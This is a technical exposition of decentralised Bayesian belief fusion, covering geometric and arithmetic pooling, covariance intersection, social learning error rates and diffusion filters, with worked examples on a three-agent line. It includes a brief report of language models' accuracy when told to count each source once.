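pooled(s) ∝ μ₁(s)^w₁ × … × μ_K(s)^w_K, where the weights are not negative and sum to one.

With two states, the pooled log-odds are the weighted average of the agents' log-odds. If agents 1 and 2 both hold odds of 4 to 1, their odds stay at 4 to 1 after any number of exchanges.

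When the state is fixed, this rule never counts a reading twice. Each agent's log-odds can be written as a sum of the evidence from all the group's readings, each multiplied by a coefficient. At the start, the coefficient is 1 for the agent's own readings and 0 for the others. A weighted average of numbers between 0 and 1 is also between 0 and 1, so no coefficient ever exceeds 1, whatever the graph or the number of rounds. *Tales told by coloured tangles* (2015) states a related identity. If the weights match, mixing a belief into each of two others and then pooling the results is the same as pooling the two first and mixing the belief in once.

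Geometric pooling makes agents underconfident. It correctly counts shared evidence only once, but it also scales down the evidence that only one agent has. Agents 1 and 2 stay at 4 to 1 when they should have 16 to 1, a belief of 0.8 instead of 0.94. The drift is 0.08 nats, twice agent 1's drift after it hears its own reading once in the table above. Averaging is better than plain multiplication only from the next message on, so a system that exchanges beliefs just once or twice may do better with multiplication. An agent can compensate for the underconfidence by raising the likelihood of its own readings to a higher power before it averages.

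Geometric pooling also has a derivation as a compromise. Kayaalp and colleagues look for the belief μ that is closest to all the neighbours' beliefs at once, in the sense that it minimises the weighted sum of the divergences from it to them:

w₁ · KL(μ ‖ μ₁) + … + w_K · KL(μ ‖ μ_K)

By the definition of the KL divergence, this equals the sum over s of μ(s) · [ln μ(s) − w₁ ln μ₁(s) − … − w_K ln μ_K(s)]. The subtracted terms are the logarithm of G(s) = μ₁(s)^w₁ × … × μ_K(s)^w_K. Let Z be the sum of G over all states, so that G/Z is the geometric pool. The whole expression then becomes

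KL(μ ‖ G/Z) − ln Z

Only the divergence depends on μ, and it is smallest, at zero, when μ is the geometric pool. The remaining term, −ln Z, measures how much the neighbours disagree. It is zero when all the beliefs are the same, and 0.20 nats for beliefs of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 with equal weights. The derivation shows that the pool is a good compromise between beliefs, but not that the pool is close to the centralised posterior, because the derivation doesn't use the evidence behind the beliefs.

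### Arithmetic pooling

If the divergences run the other way, from the neighbours' beliefs to μ, the minimiser is the ordinary weighted average of the probabilities:

pooled(s) = w₁ · μ₁(s) + … + w_K · μ_K(s)

This is *arithmetic pooling*. In the line, before any messages, the rules compare as follows, with equal weights for the two averages:

| rule | readings 1, 1, 0 | drift (nats) | readings 1, 1, 1 | drift (nats) |
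|---|---|---|---|---|
| product | 0.80 | 0 | 0.985 | 0 |
| geometric pool | 0.61 | 0.081 | 0.80 | 0.165 |
| arithmetic pool | 0.60 | 0.092 | 0.80 | 0.165 |

The product is exact here because the three beliefs share only the prior. The two averages are almost the same, and both favour the right state. With separate evidence and equal priors, an equal-weight geometric pool of K agents always favours the same state as the product, because it divides each of the product's log-odds by K. An arithmetic pool can favour a different state. If three agents with sensors of different quality give state 1 probabilities of 0.95, 0.25 and 0.25, the product gives it 0.68, the geometric pool 0.56 and the arithmetic pool 0.48.

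The result of arithmetic pooling also depends on whether agents pool before or after they update. Suppose two agents give state 1 probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and then both see the same further reading of 1. If they pool first and then update, they get 0.8. If they update first and then pool, they get 0.72. Geometric pooling gives 0.8 both times. Koliander and colleagues list getting the same result in either order among several properties that one might want. They restate a proof that only geometric pooling has this property, among rules where the pooled probability of a state depends (before rescaling) only on the agents' probabilities for that state.

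Arithmetic pooling is safer when an agent may be badly wrong. If one agent gives a state zero probability, the geometric pool does too, whatever the others believe, while the arithmetic pool still gives it some probability if any other agent does. Koliander and colleagues report the same trade-off in target tracking, where geometric pooling suffers more from missed detections and arithmetic pooling more from false alarms. *On Pooling-Based Track Fusion Strategies* (2024) shows that the harmonic mean, another pooling rule, also avoids double counting. For readings 1, 1 and 0, the harmonic mean gives 0.60, the same as the arithmetic pool.

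*A Fundamental Limit in Decentralized Decision-Making* (Carpentiero, Scala and colleagues, 2026) notes that, for a fixed state, agents that keep taking readings and averaging in either way eventually make almost no errors. However, no decentralised rule fully matches the central observer.

### Covariance intersection

Many trackers describe their beliefs by a Gaussian, with an estimate x and a covariance matrix P that measures its uncertainty. Geometric pooling of two Gaussians gives another Gaussian:

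P⁻¹ = ω · P_A⁻¹ + (1 − ω) · P_B⁻¹

x = P · [ω · P_A⁻¹ x_A + (1 − ω) · P_B⁻¹ x_B]

Engineers call this *covariance intersection*. If the errors were independent, the agent could add the two inverse covariances in full. Suppose agent A estimates a target's east–west position with a variance of 1 and its north–south position with a variance of 4, and agent B has the reverse. With ω = 1/2, covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.6 in each direction, while the formula for independent errors gives 0.8. With only one direction to estimate, the best ω is 0 or 1, so the agent keeps the more precise estimate and ignores the other.

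The true error is never larger on average than P indicates, whatever the correlation between the two estimates, provided that P_A and P_B don't understate the errors of those estimates. In one dimension, the error of the fused estimate is P times a weighted average of e_A/P_A and e_B/P_B, where e_A and e_B are the errors of the two estimates. The square of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the squares, so the expected squared error is at most P² · [ω/P_A + (1 − ω)/P_B], which equals P. The same steps work for matrices.

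Users usually choose ω to minimize the trace or determinant of P. Trumpf, Zamani and Manzie (2025), in *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates*, proved that no linear, unbiased rule for two estimates can do better than this and still be safe for every possible correlation. Researchers already knew this for estimates of the whole state, and the new proof extends it to agents that each estimate only part of the state.

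Drawing the uncertainty of each estimate as an ellipse shows why. Across all possible correlations, the ellipses of the best fused estimates fill the overlap of the two. A rule that is safe for every correlation must therefore produce an ellipse that covers the whole overlap, and the tightest such ellipses belong to the covariance intersection family. *State Estimation* (2026) criticises the method as pessimistic because it treats all the data as fully correlated. Trumpf and colleagues' result means that an agent can't avoid this pessimism unless it knows something about the correlation.

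### What "conservative" guarantees

A fusion rule is *conservative* if it doesn't overstate what the agents know. For Gaussians, the usual definition is the guarantee above. Conservativeness is harder to define for other distributions, because variance is a poor summary of a belief with several peaks. *Formal Definitions of Conservative PDFs* (Lubold and Taylor, 2019) gives a strict definition and a weak one. Both compare the smallest region that holds a given share of the probability, such as 90%, under the fused belief and under the correct posterior.

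Under the strict definition, the fused belief's region must contain the posterior's region for every share of probability. For very small shares, the two beliefs must therefore peak at the same point. But the posterior's peak depends on the evidence the agents share. Suppose two agents estimate a position as 0 and 2, each with variance 1. If their shared evidence is an estimate of 1 with variance 2, the correct posterior peaks at 1. If the shared estimate is −1 instead, it peaks at 1.67. A rule without access to the shared evidence gives the same answer in both cases, so it can't match both peaks, and no such rule is strictly conservative.

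The weak definition requires the regions to compare properly only from some share upwards. Lubold and Taylor proved that arithmetic pooling, geometric pooling and a family of rules that includes both satisfy it. Their proof shows that, far enough out, the pooled belief always has more probability than the correct posterior. This is useful to a robot that must keep well clear of an obstacle, but guarantees little about the middle of the distribution. The proof also requires beliefs that spread over an entire continuous space, so it doesn't apply to a hidden state with finitely many values.

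If the hidden state is fixed, has finitely many possible values and starts with equal priors, an agent using geometric pooling gives a false state odds of k to 1 or more against the true one at most one time in k. To see why, consider the ratio of a reading's likelihood under the false state to its likelihood under the true one. Over the readings that the true state produces, this ratio averages at most 1. The average stays at most 1 if we raise the ratio to a power between 0 and 1, or multiply such terms for independent readings. Under geometric pooling, the agent's odds are exactly such a product, so the bound follows from Markov's inequality. Counting a reading twice squares its ratio, which breaks this guarantee. With a sensor that is right 80% of the time, the squared ratio averages 0.8 × (1/4)² + 0.2 × 4² = 3.25.

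The guarantee holds on average, so a pooled belief can be overconfident in a particular case. Suppose two agents share two readings of 1, and then each privately reads a 0. Both believe in state 1 with probability 0.8, so both kinds of average give 0.8. The four readings cancel, so the centralised posterior is 0.5. But the pool also gives 0.8 when the shared readings cancel and both private readings are 1, which happens much more often. Across all cases where the pool gives 0.8, state 1 is true 86% of the time.

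The agents must also fix the weights in advance. If an agent gives all the weight to whichever of K beliefs is most confident, the bound rises from 1/k to K/k. Covariance intersection usually avoids this problem because its weights depend on the covariances, which in a linear Gaussian model don't depend on the readings.

### When agents know something about the overlap

Two agents often know roughly how much of their evidence they share. *Split covariance intersection* uses this by separating each estimate's error into an independent part and a part whose correlation is unknown. Suppose two estimates of a position each have variance 1, half of it independent. Averaging them reduces the independent part from 0.5 to 0.25 and leaves the other part at 0.5 in the worst case, so the total is 0.75. Covariance intersection would give 1, and assuming full independence would give 0.5. *Revisiting Split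 Covariance Intersection* (2025) states the general problem as finding the smallest error bound that holds for every covariance the agents consider possible.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, measured how much an agent loses by ignoring partial independence. In their setting, two sources each give three reports about a state with two values, and each report is right 65% of the time. They varied the correlation between the errors of one source's reports. When all three reports from a source agree, their weight in the exact posterior, in units of one independent report, is:

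| correlation | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| worth of three agreeing reports | 3.00 | 1.70 | 1.27 | 1.00 |

The popular rule "count each source once" gives the reports a weight of 1 in every column, so it is exact only when they are copies of each other.

Shao and colleagues then gave four language models the reports and all the probabilities needed for the exact posterior, with and without an instruction to count each source once. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly in all 744 cases, and their mean squared distance from the exact posterior rose by 0.044. GPT-6 Luna followed it in only 165 cases, and its answers improved slightly. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction made answers worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies. The effect switched from harmful to helpful at a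 correlation somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6.

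## A fixed state: how close repeated averaging comes to the centralised decision

Geometric pooling by itself only spreads evidence that the agents already have. New readings usually keep arriving, so agents alternate between reading and pooling, which is called *social learning*. If the state is fixed, every agent that follows the rule learns the truth, and with suitable weights its error probability falls at the same exponential rate as the central observer's. But most agents remain more likely to err than the central observer, by a factor that never shrinks to one.

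### Update, then pool

Lalitha, Javidi and Sarwate (2014), in *Social Learning and Distributed Hypothesis Testing*, analysed the rule in the following form. At each step, every agent k

1. takes a reading x and applies Bayes' rule to its own belief: ψₖ(s) ∝ μₖ(s) · Lₖ(x | s)
2. sends ψₖ to its neighbours
3. pools the beliefs it receives with its own: new μₖ(s) ∝ ψ₁(s)^a(k,1) × … × ψ_K(s)^a(k,K)

Here a(k,j) is the weight that agent k gives agent j in the combination matrix A. With two states, the whole rule is one line of arithmetic on the agents' log-odds λ. If ℓⱼ is the log-likelihood ratio of agent j's new reading (1.386 or −1.386 in the line), then

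new λₖ = sum over j of a(k,j) · (λⱼ + ℓⱼ)

In each step, agents take a reading and then send their beliefs. Agent 1 therefore hears about agent 2's reading in the same step and agent 3's one step later, both one step sooner than in the earlier example of relayed readings.

### When every agent learns the truth

Under this rule, every agent's belief in the true state converges to 1 if information can travel through the graph from any agent to any other, if for each pair of states at least one agent can tell them apart, and if every agent starts with a nonzero belief in the true state. Lalitha and colleagues give an example with four states arranged in a two-by-two grid, where one agent's sensor reveals only the column and the other's only the row. Neither agent can identify the state alone, however many readings it takes, but they can identify it together.

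The proof for two states is short. If we apply the rule t times, agent k's log-odds become a sum of everyone's past readings, each multiplied by an entry of a power of A. As a reading gets older, its multiplier approaches a number vⱼ that depends on the agent j who took the reading but not on k. This number is agent j's *influence*. By the law of large numbers, agent k's log-odds for the truth, divided by t, approach

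v₁D₁ + … + v_K D_K

where Dⱼ is the average evidence for the truth in one of agent j's readings. Every influence is positive in a connected graph, and at least one Dⱼ is positive, so the odds for the truth grow exponentially. In the line, each Dⱼ is 0.83, and so is the weighted average.

Other papers analyse beliefs before they reach the limit. *Fast Convergence Rates for Distributed Non-Bayesian Learning* (Nedić, Olshevsky and Uribe, 2015) derives explicit finite-time rates that depend on the number of agents. *Finite-time Analysis of the Distributed Detection Problem* (Shahrampour, Rakhlin and Jadbabaie, 2015) compares a similar rule with its centralised counterpart, using a loss based on the KL divergence. The bound on this loss depends on the number of agents, the quality of their sensors and the spectral gap, 1 − ρ₂.

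The graph doesn't need to carry information in every direction. Mitra, Richards and Sundaram (2019), in *A New Approach to Distributed Hypothesis Testing and Non-Bayesian Learning*, found the minimal condition for a fixed graph, which is that every agent that can't distinguish two states must be able to receive information, directly or through others, from an agent that can. They proved that this is enough for their own rule, which takes minimums instead of averages. No rule can work without it when readings are independent given the state, because some agent would never receive evidence that separates the two states.

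### The likelihood weight

Averaging still leaves the agents underconfident. In the line, it divides the evidence from three readings by three. To compensate, each agent can raise the likelihood of its own reading to a power γ, the *likelihood weight*, before pooling. Setting γ = K cancels the division.

Suppose the agents read 1, 1 and 0 and then exchange beliefs without taking new readings. The centralised posterior for state 1 is 0.8.

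| | agent 1 | agent 2 | agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| weight 3, after 1 round | 0.985 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| weight 3, after 3 rounds | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| weight 3, after 10 rounds | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| weight 3, in the limit | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| weight 1, in the limit | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

With weight 3, the agents reach the right answer, but agent 1 is overconfident on the way. After one round, its own reading counts 3 × 2/3 = 2 times. Agent 1's drift rises from zero before the first message to 0.35 nats after it. The earlier guarantee that a pooled belief rarely strongly favours a false state fails, because it requires that no reading count more than once.

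If the prior is uniform, the weight has no effect on which state an agent picks, because multiplying everyone's log-odds by three doesn't change their sign. But the weight does matter if an agent acts on how confident it is.

A weight of K is right only if A is doubly stochastic, so that every agent's influence is 1/K. If each agent in the line gave equal weight to everyone it hears, including itself, the influences would be 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, and agent 2's readings would count one and a half times as much as the others'. The error probability would then be multiplied by 0.527 at each step instead of 0.512, which would make errors roughly 17 times as frequent after 100 steps.

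Huang and Wang (2024), in *On the Price of Decentralization in Decentralized Detection*, proved that agents can correct for unequal trust by using a likelihood weight of 1/vⱼ, which amplifies the evidence of agents whom the others trust little. With this weight, every agent's error probability falls at the same exponential rate as the central observer's. An agent doesn't need extra weight for having a better sensor, because its likelihoods already make its readings count for more.

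Agents can estimate their influences without knowing the whole graph. Each starts with a positive number and repeatedly divides it among the agents it listens to, in proportion to the weights it gives them. The numbers converge to the influences, up to a common factor that affects the agents' confidence but not their choices. The method requires links that work in both directions. In Huang and Wang's simulations of 1,000 random networks of 50 agents, the corrected rule's error probability fell clearly faster than the original's.

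The central observer's exponential rate is hard to match because it grows in proportion to the number of identical sensors. Agents who see only each other's actions can't match it, because the slowest learner's rate has a fixed cap. Brandl also considered rational agents who see their neighbours' readings as well as their actions. Their learning rate still has a cap, which depends on the size of the largest neighbourhood and not on the size of the group.

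### A gap made of recent evidence

We can now work out how far an agent's log-odds are from the centralised posterior's if A is doubly stochastic and the likelihood weight is K. The central observer counts each reading exactly once. Agent k counts agent j's n-th most recent reading K · Aⁿ(k,j) times, where n = 1 is the current one. Since both start from the same uniform prior, the gap is

gap = sum over n and j of (K · Aⁿ(k,j) − 1) · ℓⱼ(n)

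where ℓⱼ(n) is the log-likelihood ratio of that reading. Entries of Aⁿ approach 1/K at a geometric rate that ρ₂ governs, so the bracket fades to zero as the reading ages. For agent 1 in the line, the counts are:

| age of reading | agent 1's | agent 2's | agent 3's |
|---|---|---|---|
| current step | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| one step old | 1.67 | 1 | 0.33 |
| two steps old | 1.44 | 1 | 0.56 |
| five steps old | 1.13 | 1 | 0.87 |

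Agent 1 overcounts its own recent evidence and undercounts agent 3's by the same amount. If dₙ is the difference between their n-th most recent log-likelihood ratios, the gap is

d₁ + (2/3) · d₂ + (4/9) · d₃ + …

The average gap is zero because the two sensors are equally good. Given the state, one reading's log-likelihood ratio has a variance of 1.23, so each dₙ has a variance of 2.46. The whole sum has a variance of 2.46 × (1 + 4/9 + 16/81 + …) = 4.43, or a standard deviation of 2.1. The gap can never exceed 8.3, while the centralised log-odds for the truth grow by 2.5 per step on average, so the drift in nats goes to zero.

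Agent 2 gives every agent a weight of 1/3, so it counts every reading exactly once and holds the centralised posterior at every step.

With a likelihood weight of 1, each agent's log-odds grow by only 0.83 per step. The gap grows without bound, by 1.66 per step, the same rate as for an isolated agent. The averaging agent still makes far fewer errors than an isolated one because its log-odds fluctuate much less.

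For any symmetric A, the variance of the gap is at most

K(K − 1) · ρ₂² / (1 − ρ₂²)

times the variance of a single log-likelihood ratio, or of the largest if the sensors differ. In the line, this bound is 4.8 times the single variance, and the true value for an end agent is 3.6 times. The bound grows without limit as ρ₂ approaches 1, which is why long, sparse networks do badly.

### Why no rule matches the central observer

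Two error probabilities can fall at the same exponential rate without ever becoming close. If one is e⁻ᵗ and the other is 100e⁻ᵗ, the second is always 100 times as large. Carpentiero and colleagues proved that a factor of this kind remains whatever rule the agents use, unless everyone is directly linked. The argument relies only on the delay with which data cross the graph:

1. Let d(j,k) be the number of links on the shortest path from agent j to agent k, minus one, or zero for agent k's own readings. At step t, agent k can know nothing about readings that agent j took after step t − d(j,k).
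2. No message holds more information than the raw readings behind it. So no rule can do better than an agent that has every reading that could have reached it and picks the most probable state.
3. Even this agent always lacks the same number of readings, which is the sum of its distances d(j,k).
4. Once there are many readings, each further reading from agent j multiplies the error probability by a constant cⱼ, which is below 1 if its sensor is informative. An agent that lacks such a reading has an error probability 1/cⱼ times as large. Since the number of missing readings stays the same, so does the total factor.

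For two states r and s, the constant is

cⱼ = sum over x of Lⱼ(x | s)ᵘ · Lⱼ(x | r)¹⁻ᵘ

where u is the number between 0 and 1 that makes the product c₁ × … × c_K smallest. By symmetry, u is 1/2 in all the examples here. The ratio of agent k's error probability to the central observer's then approaches at least

(1/c₁)^d(1,k) × … × (1/c_K)^d(K,k)

To prove the fourth step, Carpentiero and colleagues reweight the distribution of the readings so that a mistake becomes a typical event, then calculate its probability with a refined version of the central limit theorem. With more than two states, nearly all the errors in the long run come from confusing the pairs of states that are hardest to tell apart.

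Agents can reach this limit by relaying their labelled likelihoods, as described earlier, so it is the exact price of distance.

The theorem requires log-likelihood ratios that vary continuously, which rules out sensors that report only 0 or 1. In the line with 80% sensors, c is 0.8, and the formula would make an end agent err 1.25 times as often as the central observer. The actual ratio is 1 at even steps and about 1.56 at odd ones, with a geometric mean of 1.25. It alternates because the end agent has one reading fewer than the central observer, and an even number of these readings is no better than the odd number just below it, since the extra reading can at most produce a tie.

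The relative effect of a missing reading fades over time when an agent estimates a quantity, but not when it chooses between states. If three sensors measure a temperature for t steps, an agent that lacks one reading has a mean squared error 3t/(3t − 1) times the central observer's, and this ratio approaches 1 as t grows. When the agent chooses between states, each reading reduces the error probability by a constant factor, so lacking one reading raises it by that factor however large t is.

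### The equivalent delay

It is often easier to express the loss as time. Carpentiero and colleagues show that agent k's error probability follows the central observer's with a fixed delay. When the hardest pairs of states all have the same loss, the delay is

T = q₁ · d(1,k) + … + q_K · d(K,k)

where qⱼ is agent j's share of the group's information, ln cⱼ / (ln c₁ + … + ln c_K). If all sensors are equally good, the delay is the average distance. An end agent in the line lacks one reading and each step brings three, so its delay is a third of a step. If only agent 3 had a working sensor, agent 1's delay would be a full step. If only agent 2 had one, it would be zero. Waiting doesn't let the agent catch up, because the central observer keeps receiving new readings too.

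How the delay grows with the number of agents depends on the graph. In a one-way ring, where each agent hears only the one behind it, the delay is (K − 1)(K − 2)/(2K), which is close to K/2 for large groups. An agent at the end of a row has the same delay. In a random graph with just enough links to be connected, typical distances are short and the delay grows roughly with the logarithm of K. For links with probability 1.1 · ln K / K, the approximation that Carpentiero and colleagues use gives these delays in steps:

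| agents | one-way ring | random graph |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 498.5 | 2.6 |

An agent's loss also depends on how close it is to the agents with good sensors. In a simulation with 50 agents and three states, only five agents could tell all the states apart. The loss was smaller for agents that had those five as neighbours than for agents far from them.

### What averaging loses beyond that

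Agents that average keep a single belief and overwrite it at every step, so they can't separate old evidence from new. Huang and Wang proved that, for bounded log-likelihood ratios, their error probability is at most a constant times that of the centralised decision. The bound is very loose. For the line, with continuous and symmetric sensors whose log-likelihood ratios never exceed ln 4, it allows a factor of about 360.

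Scala and colleagues found the exact factor for two states with Gaussian readings. It follows from the log-odds gap, as a calculation for identical sensors shows. Suppose the central observer's log-odds for the truth have a mean of M, which grows with time. For Gaussian readings their variance is then 2M. With a doubly stochastic A and a likelihood weight of K, an averaging agent has the same mean but a variance of 2M + V, where V is the variance of its gap. The probability that a Gaussian quantity falls below zero behaves like e^(−mean²/(2 · variance)). The exponent is −M/4 for the central observer and approaches −M/4 + V/8 for the agent. So the ratio of their error probabilities approaches

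e^(V/8)

Scala and colleagues proved that the same formula holds when the sensors differ in quality.

Suppose each sensor in the line gives a reading with unit variance, and the two states have different means. An end agent's error probability, divided by the central observer's, approaches:

| distance between means | one reading is right | best possible rule | averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% of the time | 1.13 | 1.57 |
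| 1.68 | 80% of the time | 1.42 | 3.58 |
| 2 | 84% of the time | 1.65 | 6.05 |

The middle agent has no loss under either rule. Less noise widens the relative gap, because each missing or miscounted reading would have reduced the error probability by more. But less noise also makes the central observer's error probability fall faster, and the two effects cancel when we measure the loss as a delay. In all three rows, an end agent's delay is a third of a step under the best rule and 1.2 steps under averaging.

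The agents approach these limits quickly. After ten steps with means one apart, the central observer errs 0.31% of the time, the best-informed end agent 0.35% and an averaging end agent 0.48%.

In larger and sparser networks, averaging does much worse than the best rule. In a one-way ring of 25 agents, where each agent gives half its weight to itself and half to the agent behind it, the formula gives averaging a delay of (K − 1)(K − 2)/3 = 184 steps, compared with 11 for the best rule. Averaging's delay grows quadratically with K and the best rule's grows linearly. The full delay appears only after hundreds of steps, when every error probability is negligible, but the difference is large much earlier. After 20 steps with means 0.32 apart, the central observer is wrong 0.02% of the time, an agent with all the readings that could have reached it 0.8%, an averaging agent 6%, and an isolated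 agent 24%.

The loss varies a lot within a single network. Scala and colleagues simulated ten agents with two-way links and means 0.1 apart, and the error ratio ranged from 1.04 for a central agent to 1.47 for a peripheral one. When they removed one link and made a loop of others one-way, the central agent's ratio rose to 1.12, but the peripheral agent's fell to 1.36. A different formula for the combination weights on the same reduced graph raised the peripheral agent's ratio to 2.54, so the choice of weights can matter more than the choice of links. The second eigenvalue doesn't capture these differences because it is a single number for the whole network. In the line, ρ₂ is 2/3, but the end agents have a loss and the middle agent has none.

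### Counting the prior too often

A prior that isn't uniform causes an additional loss. With a likelihood weight of 1, averaging divides the evidence by K but leaves the prior as it is, so the prior counts K times too much relative to the evidence. If every agent starts from the correct prior, Scala and colleagues show that the error ratio has a further factor of

cosh((K − 1) · ξ / 2)

where ξ is the prior log-odds. For ten agents and a prior of 65% to 35%, this factor is about 8. In their simulation, the error probability was indeed about ten times as high as with a weight of K.

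Agents can avoid this by using a likelihood weight of K, which restores the balance between prior and evidence, or by starting from the prior raised to the power 1/K. The second method leads to the right choices but leaves the agents underconfident. If the ten agents in this example don't know the prior and start from 50% each, the extra factor is only 1.05. With a weight of 1, they therefore do much better than ten agents who start from the correct prior.

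### The dispute over rejection rates

Mitra and colleagues argue that averaging dilutes the evidence of well-informed agents, and they propose the *minimum-belief rule* instead. Each agent keeps a local belief, which it updates using only its own readings, and an actual belief, which it sends to its neighbours. For each possible state, the new actual belief is the smallest of the agent's new local belief, its previous actual belief and its neighbours' previous actual beliefs. The agent then rescales these values to sum to one.

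They judge rules by the rejection rate, the speed at which belief in a false state vanishes. Averaging with a likelihood weight of 1 rejects a false state at the weighted average rate v₁D₁ + … + v_K D_K. Mitra and colleagues proved that under their rule every agent rejects it at least as fast as the largest Dⱼ in the network. Their proof starts with the agent that has this largest Dⱼ. Its local belief in the false state falls at that rate, and taking minimums can't slow the fall. Every agent's belief in the truth eventually stays above some positive number, so rescaling can raise the belief in the false state by at most a constant factor. Each link on the way to another agent adds at most one more such factor, which doesn't affect the exponential rate.

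In one simulation, only one of five agents had an informative sensor, with a D of 0.087. Every agent reached that rate under the minimum-belief rule. Under averaging, they reached a fifth of it with five agents and a tenth with ten.

The dilution in this example comes from using a likelihood weight of 1. With a weight of K, the rejection rate rises from the average of the Dⱼ to their sum. That sum equals the minimum-belief rule's guaranteed rate when only one agent is informed, and exceeds it when several are. In the line, the guaranteed rate is 0.83, while averaging with a weight of 3 gives 2.5, the same as the centralised posterior.

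Scala and colleagues object to the rejection rate itself. Besides the earlier example, in which an agent improves its rate just by raising its belief to a power, they give two more paradoxes:

- Suppose agents reduce each Gaussian reading to a single bit that says whether it exceeds a threshold. They lose information, but by raising their beliefs to a high enough power, they can reject false states faster than a central observer with the full readings.
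- Averaging reaches its highest rejection rate when the best-informed agent has all the influence, so that the group ignores everyone else's data. For instance, if the sensors in the line are right 80%, 70% and 70% of the time, ignoring the two weaker ones raises the rate from 0.50 to 0.83. But it makes errors more frequent. The exponential rate at which the error probability falls drops from 0.40 to 0.22.

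A higher rejection rate means that the belief in a false state is eventually smaller, but how long this takes depends on chance. In two runs of the same simulation, the beliefs took about 25 and 130 steps to settle into the order predicted by their rejection rates. Until then, the agent with the higher rate can be confidently wrong. The error probability accounts for these temporary errors, while the rejection rate does not.

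Scala and colleagues then compared the rules by error probability, for three states and Gaussian readings. The minimum-belief rule and arithmetic averaging both had higher error probabilities than geometric averaging, and those probabilities fell more slowly. They also tried a star-shaped network in which only the central agent has an informative sensor, which suits the minimum-belief rule. Under this rule, the central agent did as well as the optimal observer, but the others made more errors than they would have under geometric averaging.

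One reason for these results is that the minimum-belief rule never adds up evidence. If the three agents in the line each read 1 and then keep exchanging beliefs, they all end up at 0.8, the belief that a single reading would give, while the centralised posterior is 0.985.

The errors are therefore a strong argument against the minimum-belief rule. The rejection rate is still useful for checking an agent's confidence, as long as it is compared with the centralised posterior's rate and not the highest possible rate. An agent whose rate is below the centralised posterior's is underconfident, and one whose rate is above it is overconfident.

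## A moving state: predicting, updating and averaging once per step

Agents that assume a fixed state adapt very slowly when it changes. In the line with a likelihood weight of 3, an agent's log-odds for the true state grow by about 2.5 per step. If the state flips after 200 steps, the log-odds are near 500 and then fall by 2.5 per step, so the agent needs about 200 more steps to change its mind. Bordignon, Matta and Sayed (2020), in *Adaptive Social Learning*, simulated ten agents deciding whether the weather was sunny, cloudy or rainy. The weather changed from sunny to rainy at step 200. One agent's belief began to move only around step 350. The agent switched first to cloudy, then settled on rainy around step 550.

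### The diffusion filter

Kayaalp and colleagues add the prediction step of the Bayesian filter to the rule for a fixed state. In their *diffusion filter*, every agent k does the following once per time step:

1. It carries its belief μₖ forward through the transition rule, which gives its prediction ηₖ.
2. It takes a reading x and updates with likelihood weight γ: ψₖ(s) ∝ ηₖ(s) · Lₖ(x | s)^γ
3. It sends ψₖ to its neighbours and pools geometrically with the weights in A, as for a fixed state.

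The update, like geometric pooling, can be derived as a compromise, here between staying close to the prediction ηₖ and fitting the reading x. The updated belief is the distribution ψ that minimises KL(ψ ‖ ηₖ) minus γ times the average of ln Lₖ(x | s) under ψ. With a larger γ, a reading moves the agent's belief further from its prediction.

Suppose the state in the line flips with probability 0.1 per step and γ is 3. At the first step the agents read 1, 1 and 0. Their beliefs in state 1 are then 0.985, 0.80 and 0.20, as for a fixed state. At the second step they read 0, 1 and 0.

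| | agent 1 | agent 2 | agent 3 | central observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| belief after step one | 0.985 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| prediction | 0.888 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| log-odds of the prediction | 2.07 | 1.05 | −1.05 | 1.05 |
| evidence from new readings | −4.16 | 4.16 | −4.16 | −1.39 |
| log-odds before pooling | −2.09 | 5.20 | −5.20 | −0.34 |
| log-odds after pooling | 0.34 | −0.70 | −1.73 | −0.34 |
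| belief after step two | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| drift (nats) | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0 |

Agent 1 now favours state 1, while the other agents favour state 0. Agent 2 no longer holds the centralised posterior, though it would at every step if the state were fixed. It still counts the three new readings correctly, so all of its error comes from the predictions.

Prediction shrinks strong beliefs more than weak ones. With a flip probability of 0.1, no predicted probability can exceed 0.9, which is 2.20 in log-odds. Agent 1's log-odds fall by half, from 4.16 to 2.07, and agent 2's by only a quarter, from 1.39 to 1.05. Before prediction, the agents' log-odds after step one average 1.39, the same as the central observer's. After prediction, they average 0.69, while the central observer's are 1.05. Predicting before averaging gives a different result from averaging before predicting, so errors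 in the agents' separate beliefs no longer cancel.

### When the filter is exact

The diffusion filter gives every agent the centralised posterior if all agents hear each other with equal weights 1/K, start from the same prior as the central observer, and use γ = K. The proof is by induction. If all agents hold the centralised posterior at one step, they all make the central observer's prediction, and pooling identical predictions leaves them unchanged. Each agent raises its likelihood to the power K, and pooling then raises it to the power 1/K, so the exponents cancel. This leaves the prediction times the product of all the likelihoods, which is the centralised update.

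In the example, adding a link between agents 1 and 3 and using equal weights would be enough. All three agents would hold 0.80 after the first step and 0.42 after the second. Linking every pair of agents becomes harder as the network grows, because K agents must send K(K − 1) messages at every step.

### Other rules for a moving state

The main alternatives differ in what agents send and in what they assume about the state:

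| rule | what an agent sends per step | assumption about the state |
|---|---|---|
| diffusion filter | its updated belief, once | known transition rule |
| pooling before the update | its prediction, once | known transition rule |
| adaptive social learning | its updated belief, once | no transition rule, but changes are rare |
| likelihood pooling | its estimate of the group's likelihood, once | known transition rule, and likelihoods change slowly |
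| several rounds per step | summaries of likelihoods, many times | known transition rule, and time for many messages |

**Pooling before the update.** An agent can combine its own updated belief with its neighbours' predictions, which include their readings only up to the previous step. If the agents used this rule at the second step above, agent 2 would not learn that both neighbours had just read 0. It would assign state 1 a probability of 0.89, and its drift would be 0.65 nats instead of 0.02.

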